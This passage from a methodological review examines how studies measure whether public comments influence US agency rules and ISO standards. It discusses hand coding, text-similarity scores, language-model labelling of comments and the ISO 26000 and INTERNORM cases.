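| Fine particles | Environmental groups, for the rule | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Fine particles | Industry groups, against the rule | 129 | 0 | −1 |
| Fine particles | State regulators, asking for a delay | 6 | 0 | 2 |

The environmental groups scored 1 on both rules, with almost a million letters supporting them on one and none on the other. A group's score also depends heavily on what it asks for. On the fine particles rule, the environmental groups wanted the old policy to end immediately. The EPA ended it but let states delay, so the environmental groups scored 1. The state regulators asked only for the delay, so they scored 2. Dür and De Bièvre warned that groups may ask for more than they want, and here a group that asked for less would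 have looked more successful.

Across the whole sample, Judge-Lord found little evidence that campaigns help. The best predictor of success was supporting the proposed rule, which was associated with a score about 1.5 points higher. Larger coalitions also tended to do better. Private interest coalitions scored 0.45 points higher when they ran a campaign, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. Public interest coalitions scored about one point lower when they ran one. Unlike Yackee and Yackee, Judge-Lord found that business-led coalitions did no better than others, though his sample consists largely of contentious rules and theirs did not.

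Judge-Lord does not think a million letters from supporters make an agency less willing to help. Public interest groups use campaigns to recruit members and raise money, so they often run them on rules where they expect to lose. Businesses have less reason to do that. He tested this partly by comparing each organisation with itself on different rules. Public interest groups still did worse when they had campaigned, but the difference was concentrated in the Trump administration, which disagreed with them and would probably have ruled against them anyway.

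Grossmann's *How bureaucrats make good policy* reports Maraam Dwidar's finding that agencies change their rules in response to interest groups, especially when the comments come from coalitions of different kinds of organisation. A study that treated each coalition member's letter separately would not detect this effect.

### Support from members of Congress

Campaigns might also work indirectly, by persuading members of Congress to put pressure on the agency. Rules with more mass comments also got more comments from members of Congress, though the correlation was modest (0.24). After adjusting for other factors, private interest coalitions that ran campaigns had about twice as many members of Congress on their side as those that did not. This doesn't show that the letters persuaded anyone, since the same groups may have lobbied Congress directly.

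The chapter's regression does not support the claim, made in Judge-Lord's summary of the chapter and repeated in his 2024 paper, that coalitions do better when they mobilise more members of Congress. Each additional member was associated with an increase of 0.008 points in a coalition's score, with a standard error of 0.023, which is indistinguishable from zero. Even 18 members, the most that any coalition had, would add only about 0.14 points on a scale from −2 to 2. In the comparison of organisations with themselves, the estimate was slightly negative.

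The data do not show that members of Congress generally help a coalition win. However, the sample may be too small to detect a modest effect, as Judge-Lord acknowledges for campaigns, and congressional support could matter a lot on a few rules and not at all on most.

### Why agreement with a request is not proof of its effect

The 1.5-point advantage for groups that supported the proposal may not come from influence. Agencies often finish rules with few changes, so anyone who liked the draft is likely to look successful. These groups also tend to share the agency's aims and may ask for things that officials already wanted to do. Judge-Lord therefore calls his measure success rather than influence.

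Strategic drafting can also make comments look more influential than they were. Suppose an agency wants companies to report faults within 50 days. It expects them to complain about any limit, so it proposes 40 and then "concedes" the extra ten. A coder who compares the draft with the final rule will credit the companies with a win, although the agency got exactly the rule it wanted. The comments gave the agency an excuse to raise the limit, but they did not change the final rule.

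Comments can also affect a rule in ways that comparing texts would miss. When the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, proposed its "Do Not Call" rule against unwanted telemarketing, officials expected the industry's allies in Congress to block it. Thousands of people then sent comments supporting the rule, and officials later told Judge-Lord that this response had "scared off" those members of Congress. If they were right, the comments may have saved the rule. A coder would see only that supporters got what they wanted, and would give them the same score if the rule had never been in danger.

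A regression that compares an organisation with itself across rules removes the effect of its permanent characteristics, such as its budget or reputation. It does not remove the effect of the organisation's reasons for campaigning on one rule and not another, which probably include its chances of winning. Judge-Lord acknowledges that it also misses changes officials made before the proposal because they expected a campaign.

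The results also depend on the coders' judgement of which requests matter most. In the product faults example, the consumer group got its definition and its form but only a third of what it wanted on the deadline. If all three requests count equally, it got 78% of what it asked for. If the deadline is the main point and counts for 80%, with 10% for each of the others, it got 47%. Coders can't tell from the rule which weighting is right, and they may not be able to tell from the group's letter, since a group that wants all three changes has no reason to admit that two of them are minor.

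Researchers weight requests differently. Balla and colleagues gave their five dimensions equal weight, which is consistent and easy to repeat but counts a small reporting change as much as a new pollution limit. Judge-Lord had coders identify each commenter's main demand and top three specific demands, and also give an overall score. This is closer to what the commenter cared about but depends more on the coder's judgment. When a comment contained requests about both the text and the timing, he put the text first, so a company that mainly wanted an extra year to comply could get it and still receive a low score.

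High agreement between coders does not solve this problem. Two coders told to count every request equally may agree almost perfectly on a score of 78%, even if the group regards the result as a defeat.

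## Comparing comments and rule texts by software

Judge-Lord's coders covered only 76 rules, a tiny fraction of what agencies issue. To cover more rules, researchers use software to check whether a rule's text moved towards what commenters wrote. Software can do this for thousands of rules, but it usually measures whether two texts resemble each other, which is weaker evidence than a coder's judgement that a group got what it asked for.

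### Giving each document one score

Klüver (2009), in *Interest group influence on EU policy-making*, used a program called Wordfish, which estimates each author's policy position from how often they use each word. The European Commission publishes a consultation paper, interest groups send submissions, and the Commission then issues a proposal. Klüver placed all three on the same line and checked whether the Commission had moved towards each group. Wordfish assumes that the number of times word *j* appears in text *i* follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts, with this expected value:

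expected count = exp(αᵢ + ψⱼ + βⱼ × ωᵢ)

Here α accounts for the length of the text and ψ for how common the word is across all the texts. β measures how well the word separates one side from the other, and ω is the author's position. The program uses only the word counts to find the values that fit them best. If α and ψ add up to 1 for the word "burden" and its β is 0.8, a group at position 1 should use the word about six times (e^1.8) and a group at −1 about once (e^0.2).

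The researcher doesn't tell the program what the line measures, so it could run from looser to stricter regulation, or it could separate lawyers from engineers. Klüver reduced this risk by deleting passages unrelated to the policy. She also deleted questions that groups had copied from the consultation paper, because the copied text would have made the groups look closer to the Commission than they were.

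Wordfish distances are also hard to compare across issues. The software sets the average position on every issue to 0 and the standard deviation to 1, whether the groups disagree about everything or about one detail. A shift of half a point may therefore be large on one issue and trivial on another. Klüver replaced the raw distances with three measures: whether the Commission moved in the group's direction, whether it ended up closer to the group, and by what proportion the gap changed. Results from the three correlated at 0.82 or more.

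Klüver's preliminary results covered 15 of a planned 59 issues. The Commission moved towards 52.4% of the groups that represented a section of society, such as farmers or chemical companies, and 50.0% of those that promoted a cause, such as environmental protection. We would expect about half even if the Commission had moved at random, because any move along a line is towards the groups on one side and away from those on the other. Klüver, like Dür and colleagues, argued that luck alone would not produce a systematic pattern of success. Her comparison of the two types of group showed no such pattern, so it is not evidence that either had influence.

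RegRank, another method from this period, scores documents by topic and tone. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Measuring the Impact of Public Comments* (2014), Kirilenko, Mankad and Michailidis applied it to 104 proposed rules, 67 final rules and about 60,000 comments at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates US derivatives markets. They found that the agency routinely adjusted its rules in the direction of comments from finance professionals, but not of those from other occupations. Comments representing the public interest did affect whether the agency finished a rule, which a study of final rules alone would miss. The Center warned that it is hard to attribute changes to comments because so much analysis and communication takes place between a proposal and a final rule. Tone is also a crude guide to what people want, since two companies can write equally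 negative letters, one because a limit is too strict and the other because it is too loose.

### Splitting rules into obligations

A single score cannot show that an agency extended one deadline, tightened one limit and left the rest of a rule unchanged. More recent studies therefore compare individual obligations, which are binding requirements such as a deadline or a reporting duty. Andrew Leahey helped establish this approach in a 2026 post for the Yale Journal on Regulation, where he extracted every instruction about what someone must or may not do. In this approach, researchers split the rules into obligations, match comments to them, pair each proposed obligation with its final version, and classify the change.

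Fan and Yao (2026), in *Who Gets Heeded*, used software to split the rules from 36 EPA rulemakings into separate obligations. A grammar parser picked out sentences with words such as "must", "shall" and "may not". A language model, GPT-5, then checked each candidate and divided compound sentences. A further pass to find obligations the parser had missed added 278 to the 569 already found in one proposed rule. Fan and Yao checked 66 obligations from a rule on renewable fuels by hand and accepted 63. The three errors all had the form "EPA may publish", which gives the agency a choice and requires nothing of companies. Fan and Yao did not measure how many obligations the whole process missed.

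Splitting a rule into obligations requires judgement. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar process to rules from 44 federal agencies. One was a short proposal to close part of the Eagle River in Alaska to the public. The software extracted a ban on entering the area, a statement that the area is permanently closed, an exception for authorised people and a duty on the Army to enforce the rule. The first two mean nearly the same thing, so an agency that merged them into one sentence could appear to have dropped an obligation. The method also ignores the agency's reasons for a rule. Courts can strike down a rule that lacks a reasoned explanation, so many comments attack the evidence behind it, and those comments may match no obligation.

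To match comments to obligations, Fan and Yao first discarded pairs that had little in common. GPT-5 classified the remaining 398,509 pairs, labelling 20,126 of them (5%) as cases where the comment addressed the obligation. Fan and Yao then judged 100 pairs without seeing the model's answers. Agreement was good, with a kappa of 0.82 on whether the comment addressed the obligation and about 0.70 on whether it was for or against.

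The wording of the model's instructions can matter a lot at this step. Spangher and colleagues tested a smaller model, GPT-5 mini, on comments that an earlier researcher had matched to replies from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator. The model agreed with those matches only 67% of the time, because it rejected pairs in which the commenter and the agency took opposite sides. When the researchers told it that a reply can address opponents as well as supporters, agreement rose to 96%.

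### Cosine similarity and the word that reverses a duty

Pairing the old and new versions of an obligation usually relies on cosine similarity. The software turns each text into a list of numbers, for example the number of times each word appears, and compares the lists:

cosine similarity = (A · B) / (|A| × |B|)

The numerator multiplies the matching entries and adds up the results. Each term in the denominator is the square root of the sum of one list's squared entries. Dividing by these terms stops long texts from scoring higher just because they are long. For word counts, the result runs from 0 (no words in common) to 1 (the same words in the same proportions).

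Suppose the proposed rule on product faults includes this sentence: "A manufacturer must disclose the name of each customer who reports any fault." After complaints about privacy, the agency changes "disclose" to "withhold". Each version has 13 different words and they share 12, so the similarity is 12/13, or 0.92, although the duty is reversed. Now suppose the agency had kept the duty but rewritten it as "Makers have to identify all customers who complain about defective products." The only word this shares exactly with the original is "who", so the similarity is 0.08. A program that counts shared words would therefore score the reversal as a much smaller change than the paraphrase.

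Newer software uses sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers produced by a neural network trained to give similar lists to sentences with similar meanings. It handles paraphrases much better than older software. But a sentence that requires disclosure and one that forbids it may still score as very similar, because they are about the same subject and use nearly the same words.

Fan and Yao used embeddings to score how similar the texts were. They counted an obligation as unchanged at 0.95 or above, edited from 0.85 to 0.95, modified from 0.55 to 0.85, and dropped if it scored below 0.55. "Edited" was supposed to mean that the wording had changed but the duty had not. To test this, the two researchers compared 150 pairs of texts without seeing the scores and asked whether a company would have to behave differently under the new version. They agreed on 96% of the pairs. But on whether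 a change was editorial or substantive, the software's labels matched their final answers little better than chance (kappa 0.137). The software had labelled 58 changes to heavily discussed obligations as edits, but most were substantive, and only 15 obligations in that group counted as edited after the correction.

The choice of pairing rule matters even more than the cut-off for edits. Fan and Yao let an obligation pair with a similar sentence anywhere in the final rule, and found that the EPA had dropped only 210 of 12,243. When they required the paired sentence to be in the same numbered section, the share of obligations counted as modified rose from 27.4% to 61.8%, mainly because the EPA often renumbers sections. Among the provisions that Spangher and colleagues could trace, agencies dropped 43%. Leahey, in the Yale Journal on Regulation, found that only about a third of provisions survived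 unchanged and that agencies removed most of them entirely. He concluded that the process works more like a filter than like line-by-line editing.

Some of this variation is probably real, since the studies covered different agencies and years. But it is hard to believe that the share of proposed obligations that agencies drop ranges from under 2% to more than half. A strict pairing rule will count a rewritten obligation as one deletion and one addition, and a loose one will pair a deleted obligation with a neighbour that has similar wording. The share will not be a reliable figure until researchers check more of these pairs by hand.

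### Looking for borrowed wording

Text reuse detection looks for runs of words that appear in two documents. Judge-Lord used it to find copies of form letters. To study influence, researchers look for wording that appears in a comment and the final rule but not in the proposal. *The Environmental Justice Movement and Bureaucratic Policymaking*, another chapter of his dissertation, applies the same logic to ideas. If a draft does not mention environmental justice, activists raise it and the final policy addresses it, the activists may have made a difference.

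Wording that appears in a comment and the final rule but not in the proposed rule is better evidence of influence than similarity between the comment and the final rule alone, because it excludes text the agency had already written. However, the commenter and the agency may both have copied a phrase from the same statute, court ruling or industry standard, and the agency might have added it without the comment.

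Costa, Desmarais and Hird (2019), in *Public Comments' Influence on Science Use in U.S. Rulemaking*, used text comparison to measure how similar comments on one major EPA air emissions rule were to the research cited in the agency's analyses of the rule's impact. They also measured whether those citations changed in response to the comments. Members of Congress and industry groups had the strongest effect. The researchers noted that many outsiders press for the same changes, so it is difficult to credit any one of them. An agency can also cite new research to defend a requirement it does not intend to change.

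### What happened to obligations that people commented on

Fan and Yao obtained usable obligations from 29 of their 36 rulemakings and matched them with 70,075 comments. The EPA revised 69.0% of the 168 obligations that five or more commenters had addressed, compared with 51.5% of the rest. Fan and Yao counted any edit, modification or deletion as a revision.

Part of the gap arises because some rules attract many comments and also change a lot for other reasons, such as a White House review or a lawsuit. Comparing obligations within the same rulemaking is fairer, and Fan and Yao did this with an odds ratio. The odds of revision are the chance that the agency revised an obligation divided by the chance that it did not. Across all rulemakings, the odds were 2.2 (69/31) for heavily discussed obligations and 1.1 for the others, a ratio of about 2.1. Within rulemakings, the ratio was 1.54 (95%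 confidence interval 0.83 to 2.87). A ratio of 1 would mean no association, so the data are compatible with a slight negative association, none, or a strong positive one.

The EPA revised about 6,300 of the obligations, but commenters addressed only 684. Even if the agency had revised all 684, nearly nine in ten revisions would have had no matching comment, which makes it hard to argue that comments drive most changes. However, Fan and Yao could analyse only about a third of the comments on these rulemakings. In their wider collection, 57% of comments consisted only of an attachment, and they recovered 1,634 attachments for this analysis. Organisations often send their comments as attachments, so some of the obligations that seem to have attracted no comment may have been the subject of a long legal analysis.

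Whether comments supported or opposed an obligation made no clear difference either. The agency revised 62.3% of the obligations with at least one opponent and 68.3% of those with at least one supporter, and some obligations were in both groups. Fan and Yao took this as evidence that agencies do not simply add up votes. The result is consistent with that interpretation, but "revised" does not record which way a requirement changed. If companies wanted a longer deadline and the EPA shortened it, the obligation would count as revised, just as it would if the EPA had lengthened it.

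More surprisingly, organisations made up the majority of commenters on 87% of the heavily discussed obligations that the EPA merely edited, but on only 57% of those it changed in substance. This could suggest that organisations have less influence than individuals, contrary to what Yackee and Yackee found by hand. But only 15 obligations were in the edited group, and the difference was not clear within individual rulemakings. The researchers also had to guess from comment titles which commenters were organisations, because the government's data omit organisations' names. Under a stricter method, organisations were the majority on only four of 111 obligations, too few to compare. Classifying comments by title also cannot identify a company that comments through a group it funds.

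The link between comments and revisions may also have changed over time. The gap between heavily discussed obligations and the rest was 35 percentage points for rules proposed in 2010–2012, but 18 points in the opposite direction for rules proposed in 2019–2022. Fan and Yao rightly called this breakdown exploratory. The later periods contain only four or five rulemakings each, and in one case the software had paired a 2013 proposal with a final rule from 2024.

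### How often agencies use commenters' words

DOCKET is much larger. Spangher and colleagues collected 42.3 million comments from 2016 to 2026 and used language models to extract 13.6 million claims, each a specific statement about a provision. However, 30.6 million of the comments went to the FCC, and the researchers have not yet run their matching software on those.

To find out whether agencies used commenters' wording, the researchers sampled 1,000 cases in which the software had linked a claim to a provision in a final rule. The agency had modified a proposed provision in 800 of these cases and added a new one in the other 200. GPT-5 mini sorted the cases into four groups.

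| What happened to the comment | Modified provisions | Added provisions |
|---|---|---|
| The final rule used its wording | 10.8% | 26.0% |
| The final rule addressed its concern in other words | 11.8% | 32.0% |
| Same topic, no sign of influence, or suggestion rejected | 77.4% | 42.0% |

The higher figures for added provisions make sense, since an agency that writes a new requirement after the comment period has probably learned something since the proposal. Spangher and colleagues say that agencies adopt commenters' wording 11–26% of the time when they rewrite provisions. This is slightly misleading because they counted pairs of claims and provisions, and a single rewritten provision may have dozens of matching claims, only one of which supplied the wording. At most 4% of claims are linked to a final provision, since there are about 494,000 links for 13.6 million claims.

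As one of several checks on the model's labels, a person reviewed 70 cases without seeing the model's answers. The model had labelled 51 of them as direct use of a comment's wording, and the reviewer confirmed 80% of those. The reviewer also found borrowed language in most of the other 19, so the true rate could be higher than the model's. But the reviewer may have been too generous, because the review sheet highlighted the words that the comment and the rule had in common.

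A broader but less demanding check covered 11 steps of the pipeline. One person looked at up to ten labels from each step and agreed with 97 of the 102 that they could decide. They could see the model's answer, which tends to raise agreement. The paper's main text gives the number as 50 labels per step, though the appendix reports about ten. All ten pairings of old and new provisions passed this check, but a separate review by Spangher and colleagues found more problems. They had a model sort 12,812 modified provisions by type of change, and it classed 24% as mismatches, meaning that the two versions were about different topics. It classed another 39% as cosmetic edits or clearer definitions.

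Some of the strongest examples also show that matching wording can be weak evidence of influence. In one case, the Federal Aviation Administration proposed a restricted area of airspace. A commenter wrote that the area would be active for fewer than 36 days a year, so a temporary restriction would be more suitable. The final rule still created the restricted area that the commenter opposed, but limited its use to 36 days a year. That number may well have come from the government's own plans.

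In another case, the Department of Transportation proposed requiring airlines to tell passengers when their wheelchairs had been loaded and unloaded. A commenter wanted airlines to have to notify passengers only when a wheelchair had not been loaded. The final rule requires airlines to tell passengers before the cabin door closes whether the wheelchair is on board, including whether it was too large to fit. The commenter got a useful addition to the rule but not the lighter requirement they wanted.

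### Why the figures can all be right

The remaining large study is Alexander Love's *Hearing, not heeding* (2026). According to Fan and Yao, it compared the comments agencies cited with changes in the binding text of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, and found no responsive change for about two-thirds of the citations. This fits the agencies' legal duty to answer significant comments.

Agencies revise 69% of heavily discussed obligations, make a responsive change for only a third of the comments they cite, and use the wording of about a tenth of matched comments on modified provisions. These figures are consistent because each is a share of something different. Suppose the final rule on product faults has 100 obligations that were in the proposal. Commenters addressed ten of them, and the agency revised seven of those ten and 45 of the other 90. Software links 40 claims to the seven revised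 obligations, and the new text borrows wording from four of those claims. The agency cites 30 comments in its explanation and makes a change in response to ten.

| Question | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How many of the discussed obligations did the agency revise? | 7 of 10 | 70% |
| How many of the others did it revise? | 45 of 90 | 50% |
| How many revisions had no matching comment? | 45 of 52 | 87% |
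| How many matched claims supplied wording? | 4 of 40 | 10% |
| How many citations came with a responsive change? | 10 of 30 | 33% |

One agency writing one rule could therefore produce results close to those of all three studies. Someone could quote the 70% to show that comments matter, or the 10% or the 87% to show that they do not.

Borrowing a commenter's wording is also different from changing the policy. An agency can copy a clearer definition from a trade association without altering what anyone has to do, and this would count as borrowed wording. If the agency accepts an argument completely but expresses it in its own words, or changes "60 days" to "50 days" after reading a letter that never mentions 50, that might not count. All of these measures detect only changes, so they miss comments that protected a draft, as those on the "Do Not Call" rule may have done.

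### When language models code the comments

Most of these results depend on language models that sort comments as human coders used to. The models do some of this well. In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) gave four models 1,260 comments on a Department of Agriculture rule about which foods shops must stock to accept food stamps. On a sample of 150 comments that people had classified, each model identified whether the commenter supported or opposed the rule 91–96% of the time.

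The models did much worse at identifying a comment's main theme. When they chose their own themes, all four agreed on only 1.4% of the comments, even after the researchers grouped similar labels together. When they used a list of 17 themes written by nutrition experts, they agreed on 29.9%. Their accuracy on themes ranged from 41% to 70% when compared with the human classifications. Changing the model made more difference than rewording the instructions.

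A convenience store worker, for example, wrote that the rule would force the shop to stock perishable food that would spoil. One model labeled this a burden on small stores, another labeled it wasted inventory, and two labeled it an impact on small businesses. None of these labels is wrong, but if the agency later reduced the amount of perishable food that shops had to stock, a researcher using the "wasted inventory" label would be more likely to record a success for this worker than one using the others.

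Human coders have the same difficulty, as Shapiro found when his two assistants first coded the same rule. In part of their work, Najera and colleagues relied on a single person's reading of each comment. They recommend keeping every model's labels and having a person review the comments on which the models disagree. That is sensible for an agency that wants to understand its comments. A researcher who needs one number could instead run the whole analysis with each model and report how much the result varies.

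Checks of overall accuracy can also hide errors in the labels that matter most. In another part of the DOCKET project, Spangher and colleagues used a model to label pairs of claims as making the same point, opposing points or neither. A person who independently labelled 52 of the pairs agreed with the model 87% of the time. But when four other models were given pairs that the first had labelled as opposing, they confirmed the label only 18–33% of the time and mostly labelled the claims as merely related. A study of whether an agency moved towards a group or away from it depends on identifying opposing claims correctly.

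## Comment records in an ISO committee

ISO committees usually keep their comment logs internal, so very few people have been able to count what happens to the comments on a draft. ISO 26000, the guidance standard on social responsibility, is an exception because ISO put the working group's documents online. In *Stakeholders’ Influence and Contribution to Social Standards Development*, Balzarova and Castka (2012) tracked the comments on one draft and noted that ISO had never made such data public before.

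ISO sorted the experts who developed the standard by interest as well as by country. The six groups were industry, government, consumers, labour, non-governmental organisations (NGOs), and a mixed group called "service, support, research and others". A list from February 2007 contains 364 experts and observers, including 91 from industry and 25 from labour. These people were more directly involved in drafting than most people who comment on an American rule. By September 2008, according to ISO, two experts from each group sat on the task force that revised the drafts, so a group could change the text without sending a comment.

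### How the comments became scores

Balzarova and Castka chose a working draft called N55, partly because they expected the stakeholders to disagree and the group was deciding the overall design of the standard at the time. The draft attracted 2,052 comments. For each comment, a coder looked at the passage it referred to and checked what had changed in the next draft.

A comment counted as accepted if the next draft included all or most of what it asked for, and as non-accepted if the drafters refused all or most of it. It was neutral if the result was about even, or if the commenter had only asked for clarification or more discussion. Both researchers coded the same random fifth of the comments, and their agreement was 0.89. They don't say whether this is a simple percentage or is corrected for chance. If it is a simple percentage, Cohen's kappa would be about 0.82, so the coding was consistent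 either way.

They then gave each group a score, using a formula that media researchers had developed to measure how favourable press coverage is:

acceptance = (a² − a × n) / total², if a is larger than n

Here *a* is the number of accepted comments, *n* is the number of non-accepted comments, and the total also includes neutral comments. If *n* is larger than *a*, the numerator becomes a × n − n². If the two are equal, the score is 0. The score ranges from −1, if the drafters rejected every comment, to 1, if they accepted every comment.

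Industry sent 683 comments, of which 186 were accepted and 131 were not, so its score is (34,596 − 24,366) / 466,489, or 0.02. Labour sent 89 comments, of which 25 were accepted and 16 were not, so its score is (625 − 400) / 7,921, or 0.03.

| Group | Accepted | Neutral | Non-accepted | Total | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 186 | 366 | 131 | 683 | 0.02 |
| Government | 47 | 116 | 38 | 201 | 0.01 |
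| Consumers | 74 | 116 | 60 | 250 | 0.02 |
| Labour | 25 | 48 | 16 | 89 | 0.03 |
| NGOs | 65 | 161 | 38 | 264 | 0.03 |
| Service, support, research and others | 69 | 120 | 47 | 236 | 0.03 |
| Joint and national submissions | 94 | 241 | 94 | 429 | 0.00 |

The totals add up to 2,152 because a comment from two groups counts once for each. The last row, which makes up a fifth of the ratings, covers comments from all the groups together or from national mirror committees. It is hard to know whose views these comments represent. *Can ISO, in its current form, be an organization for societal standards?* (2009), by an industry expert in the working group, reports that only 26 of 80 national delegations had members from all six groups.

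Balzarova and Castka found no significant differences between the groups, though they do not report a statistical test. A chi-square test on their counts of accepted and non-accepted comments from the six groups supports this finding, with a p-value of about 0.85. If the drafters treated every group alike, differences at least this large would occur by chance about 85% of the time.

### Neutral ratings

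The scores are all close to zero mainly because 54% of the ratings were neutral. The formula is the same as multiplying the accepted share of a group's comments by the difference between its accepted and non-accepted shares (accepted minus non-accepted). Neutral comments shrink both numbers. If labour had sent only the 41 comments that were accepted or refused, its score would have been 0.13 instead of 0.03, although it would have won and lost the same requests.

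Which group did best also depends on whether neutral comments are counted. If they are left out, the drafters accepted 63% of the NGOs' comments, the highest share, and 55% of the consumers', the lowest. If they are included, consumers come first with 30% and NGOs second to last with 25%. None of these gaps is large, but someone could use the same table to argue that the process favoured NGOs over consumers, or the reverse.

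Some comments coded as neutral may have been failures. If a trade union writes that a clause could harm workers but suggests no new wording, and the drafters leave the clause alone, these coding rules count the comment as neutral because it did not propose a change. The union would probably say that the drafters had ignored it. Groups with less experience of writing standards may send more such comments, in which case the scores would overstate their success.

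### What counted as a win

Comments supporting text in N55 counted as accepted if that text stayed in the next draft. The coding therefore cannot separate comments that helped to protect the text from those that made no difference. Balzarova and Castka do not say how many of the 560 accepted ratings were for supporting comments.

The first clause of the standard shows how easily a large group could have comments counted as accepted. The clause attracted 397 comments, nearly a fifth of the total. N55 contained three versions of it, about 80% identical, for people to choose from. Most stakeholders preferred the first or second version, while industry's support was split almost equally between all three. The next draft used most of the first version and parts of the others. Because industry had backed every version, some of its comments would count as accepted whichever one the drafters used.

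Most of the comments were also about small matters. Balzarova and Castka sorted them by purpose:

| Purpose | Share of comments |
|---|---|
| Improving the text, for example by removing repetition | 53% |
| Removing something that might have unwanted consequences | 21% |
| Promoting a position on the design, such as how strict it should be | 14% |
| Adding links to other standards and documents | 9% |
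| Calling for more discussion or complaining of being excluded | 3% |

They did not publish separate acceptance rates for each purpose. If the drafters, like the American agencies in Shapiro's study, agreed to clarifications more readily than to substantive changes, a group could have had a high acceptance rate even though the drafters rejected every change it cared about.

The drafters accepted most of the consumers' recommendations on the consumer issues section, but mostly rejected their requests for certification, in which an independent auditor confirms that an organisation complies with a standard. ISO had already dropped certification before the working group existed, after a 2002–2004 consultation showed that stakeholders were split over it. On this point, commenting on N55 was close to token consultation. Most other comments that tried to reopen agreed matters, such as the name of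 the standard, also failed.

The study also follows each comment for only one round. Many stakeholders wanted the standard to mention their own guidelines or tools, but the next draft mentioned only a few. After several more rounds of comments, the published standard mentioned many of them. A request that Balzarova and Castka coded as non-accepted might therefore have succeeded a year or two later.

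After N55, the working group received about 5,200 comments on another working draft, according to ISO. *Opinions of other organizations*, on the same industry expert's website, describes a 640-page public log of more than 3,400 comments on the committee draft, in which objections repeated earlier ones. The 2,052 comments in the study are less than a fifth of the total for these three drafts. Researchers could use the later logs to check whether repeating a request helped.

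### Whether volume made industry the most influential group

The drafters accepted a similar share of every group's comments, so Balzarova and Castka concluded that industry, which sent the most, was the most influential group. Industry did have the most accepted comments, with two and a half times as many as consumers, who came second, and more than seven times as many as labour.

Part of the difference is due to the number of experts.

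| Group | Listed experts | Comments per expert | Accepted comments per expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 91 | 7.5 | 2.0 |
| Consumers | 41 | 6.1 | 1.8 |
| NGOs | 63 | 4.2 | 1.0 |
| Labour | 25 | 3.6 | 1.0 |
| Service, support, research and others | 77 | 3.1 | 0.9 |
| Government | 67 | 3.0 | 0.7 |

Industry's experts each sent about twice as many comments as labour's. If they had commented only as often as labour's experts, industry would have sent about 324 comments and, at the same acceptance rate, had about 88 accepted, still more than any other group. Consumer experts each sent almost as many comments as industry's, but there were fewer of them.

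The bigger problem is inferring influence from accepted comments. If industry had sent another hundred grammar corrections and the drafters had accepted half, its measured influence would have risen without any change to what the standard requires. The measure would also count the same request several times if several experts made it, just as researchers count allied groups separately when they tally form letter campaigns by sponsor.

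Industry lost several of the disputes that Balzarova and Castka describe, despite its 186 accepted comments. It did get its way in opposing certification, but that was settled in advance. It wanted to keep organisational governance out of the standard, but the drafters included it, as NGOs had asked. It wanted to replace the term "supply chain" with "sphere of influence", and the drafters refused. One typical industry comment asked for a statement that the standard had no relation to legal compliance, but the next draft made respect for the rule of law a fundamental principle of social responsibility. These examples are not a representative sample, so they do not prove that industry was weak. They do make it hard to treat the number of accepted comments as evidence that industry was the strongest group.

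*ISO 26000 as a Stakeholder Dialogue* (Schmiedeknecht and Wieland, 2006) reports a survey of the working group at its Lisbon meeting in May 2006. Most respondents thought the decision-making was fair and inclusive, but the survey also identified difficulties with how influence was distributed. A count of comments would also miss the origins of some of the most important text. Atler (2011), for example, links the human rights provisions to a United Nations framework and the team behind it.

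The study better supports a more modest conclusion. The drafters do not seem to have favoured any group's comments as such, so groups that could send more people and write more comments got more of their text into the draft. That matters, particularly for groups like labour with few experts, but it shows which groups succeeded in getting text accepted, not whether they changed the outcome.

### Joining the committee to see what happens

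When a committee's comment log is closed, researchers can still submit their own comments and track what happens to them. The University of Lausanne did this from 2010 to 2014 through its INTERNORM project, which helped Swiss associations take part in ISO's committees on tourism services and nanotechnology. *Civil society organisations participating in ISO TC 228 and ISO TC 229*, by Hauert, Audétat and colleagues, lists the project's members as the largest Swiss consumers' association, two trade unions, three environmental groups and an association for people with disabilities. Only one member had worked on standards before.

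The project's staff received more than 900 emails about the two committees in two years. They summarised the documents on one-page factsheets and brought in outside specialists, including a toxicologist, to help the associations turn their concerns into proposals. *Translating Technical Diplomacy* (Graz and Hauert, 2019) reports that INTERNORM joined 11 expert groups, spent more than 45 days in meetings and submitted more than 150 comments. The Swiss national body always forwarded the comments unchanged, so any failures happened at the international level.

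Some of the comments had substantial effects. A tourism standard gained a section on handling complaints, which the project had proposed, according to ETUI (2015), a policy brief from the European Trade Union Institute. The nanotechnology committee adopted a comment on the table of thresholds above which a material needs a safety data sheet. The committees also accepted most of the project's written comments on protected natural areas and on managing the risks of nanomaterials. They rejected general remarks that came without replacement wording, which Balzarova and Castka would have coded as neutral.

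Requests that conflicted with earlier decisions did badly here too. Two requests from consumer groups were refused for reasons that did not depend on whether the groups were right about safety. The groups objected to defining nanomaterials by whether the producer intended to make them, because what matters to consumers is whether the particles are in the product. The committee refused to change the definition because its earlier documents already used it. The groups also wanted to combine three standards on adventure tourism safety, and an ISO management board refused because the original mandate was for three.

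The official feedback was mostly a single word, such as "accepted", "noted" or "refused", and INTERNORM's researchers found that a group had to be at the meeting to learn why. They knew what they had proposed and what the draft contained beforehand, which makes the complaints section better evidence of influence than a match between two texts. But they never published a count of how many of the 150 comments succeeded, so nobody can compare their results with the ISO 26000 scores. They were also assessing their own project. Graz and Hauert acknowledge that being a Swiss university project probably helped it gain recognition, so an ordinary charity might do worse.

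The associations also could not easily prove their influence to their own members. ETUI notes that when a committee drafts by consensus, an association finds it difficult or impossible to attribute an improvement to its own work. Its name still helps the standard appear broadly supported, whether or not the committee used its comments. When the Swiss standards body invited INTERNORM to lead its inactive tourism committee, the associations declined because they feared their names would be used this way.

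Whether a member took part could matter more than what it argued. In one vote, INTERNORM was the only member of the Swiss committee to take part, so its rejection of a draft on labelling products that contain nanomaterials became Switzerland's official position. Most other countries voted in favour, and the draft passed.

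## Ballots and formal objections at ISO, IEEE and the W3C

INTERNORM determined Switzerland's vote on the nanomaterials draft, but the result would have been the same if Switzerland had voted differently. A vote is pivotal if changing it alone would change the result. Researchers can calculate this from the tally and the approval rule, whereas they have to guess at most other counterfactuals.

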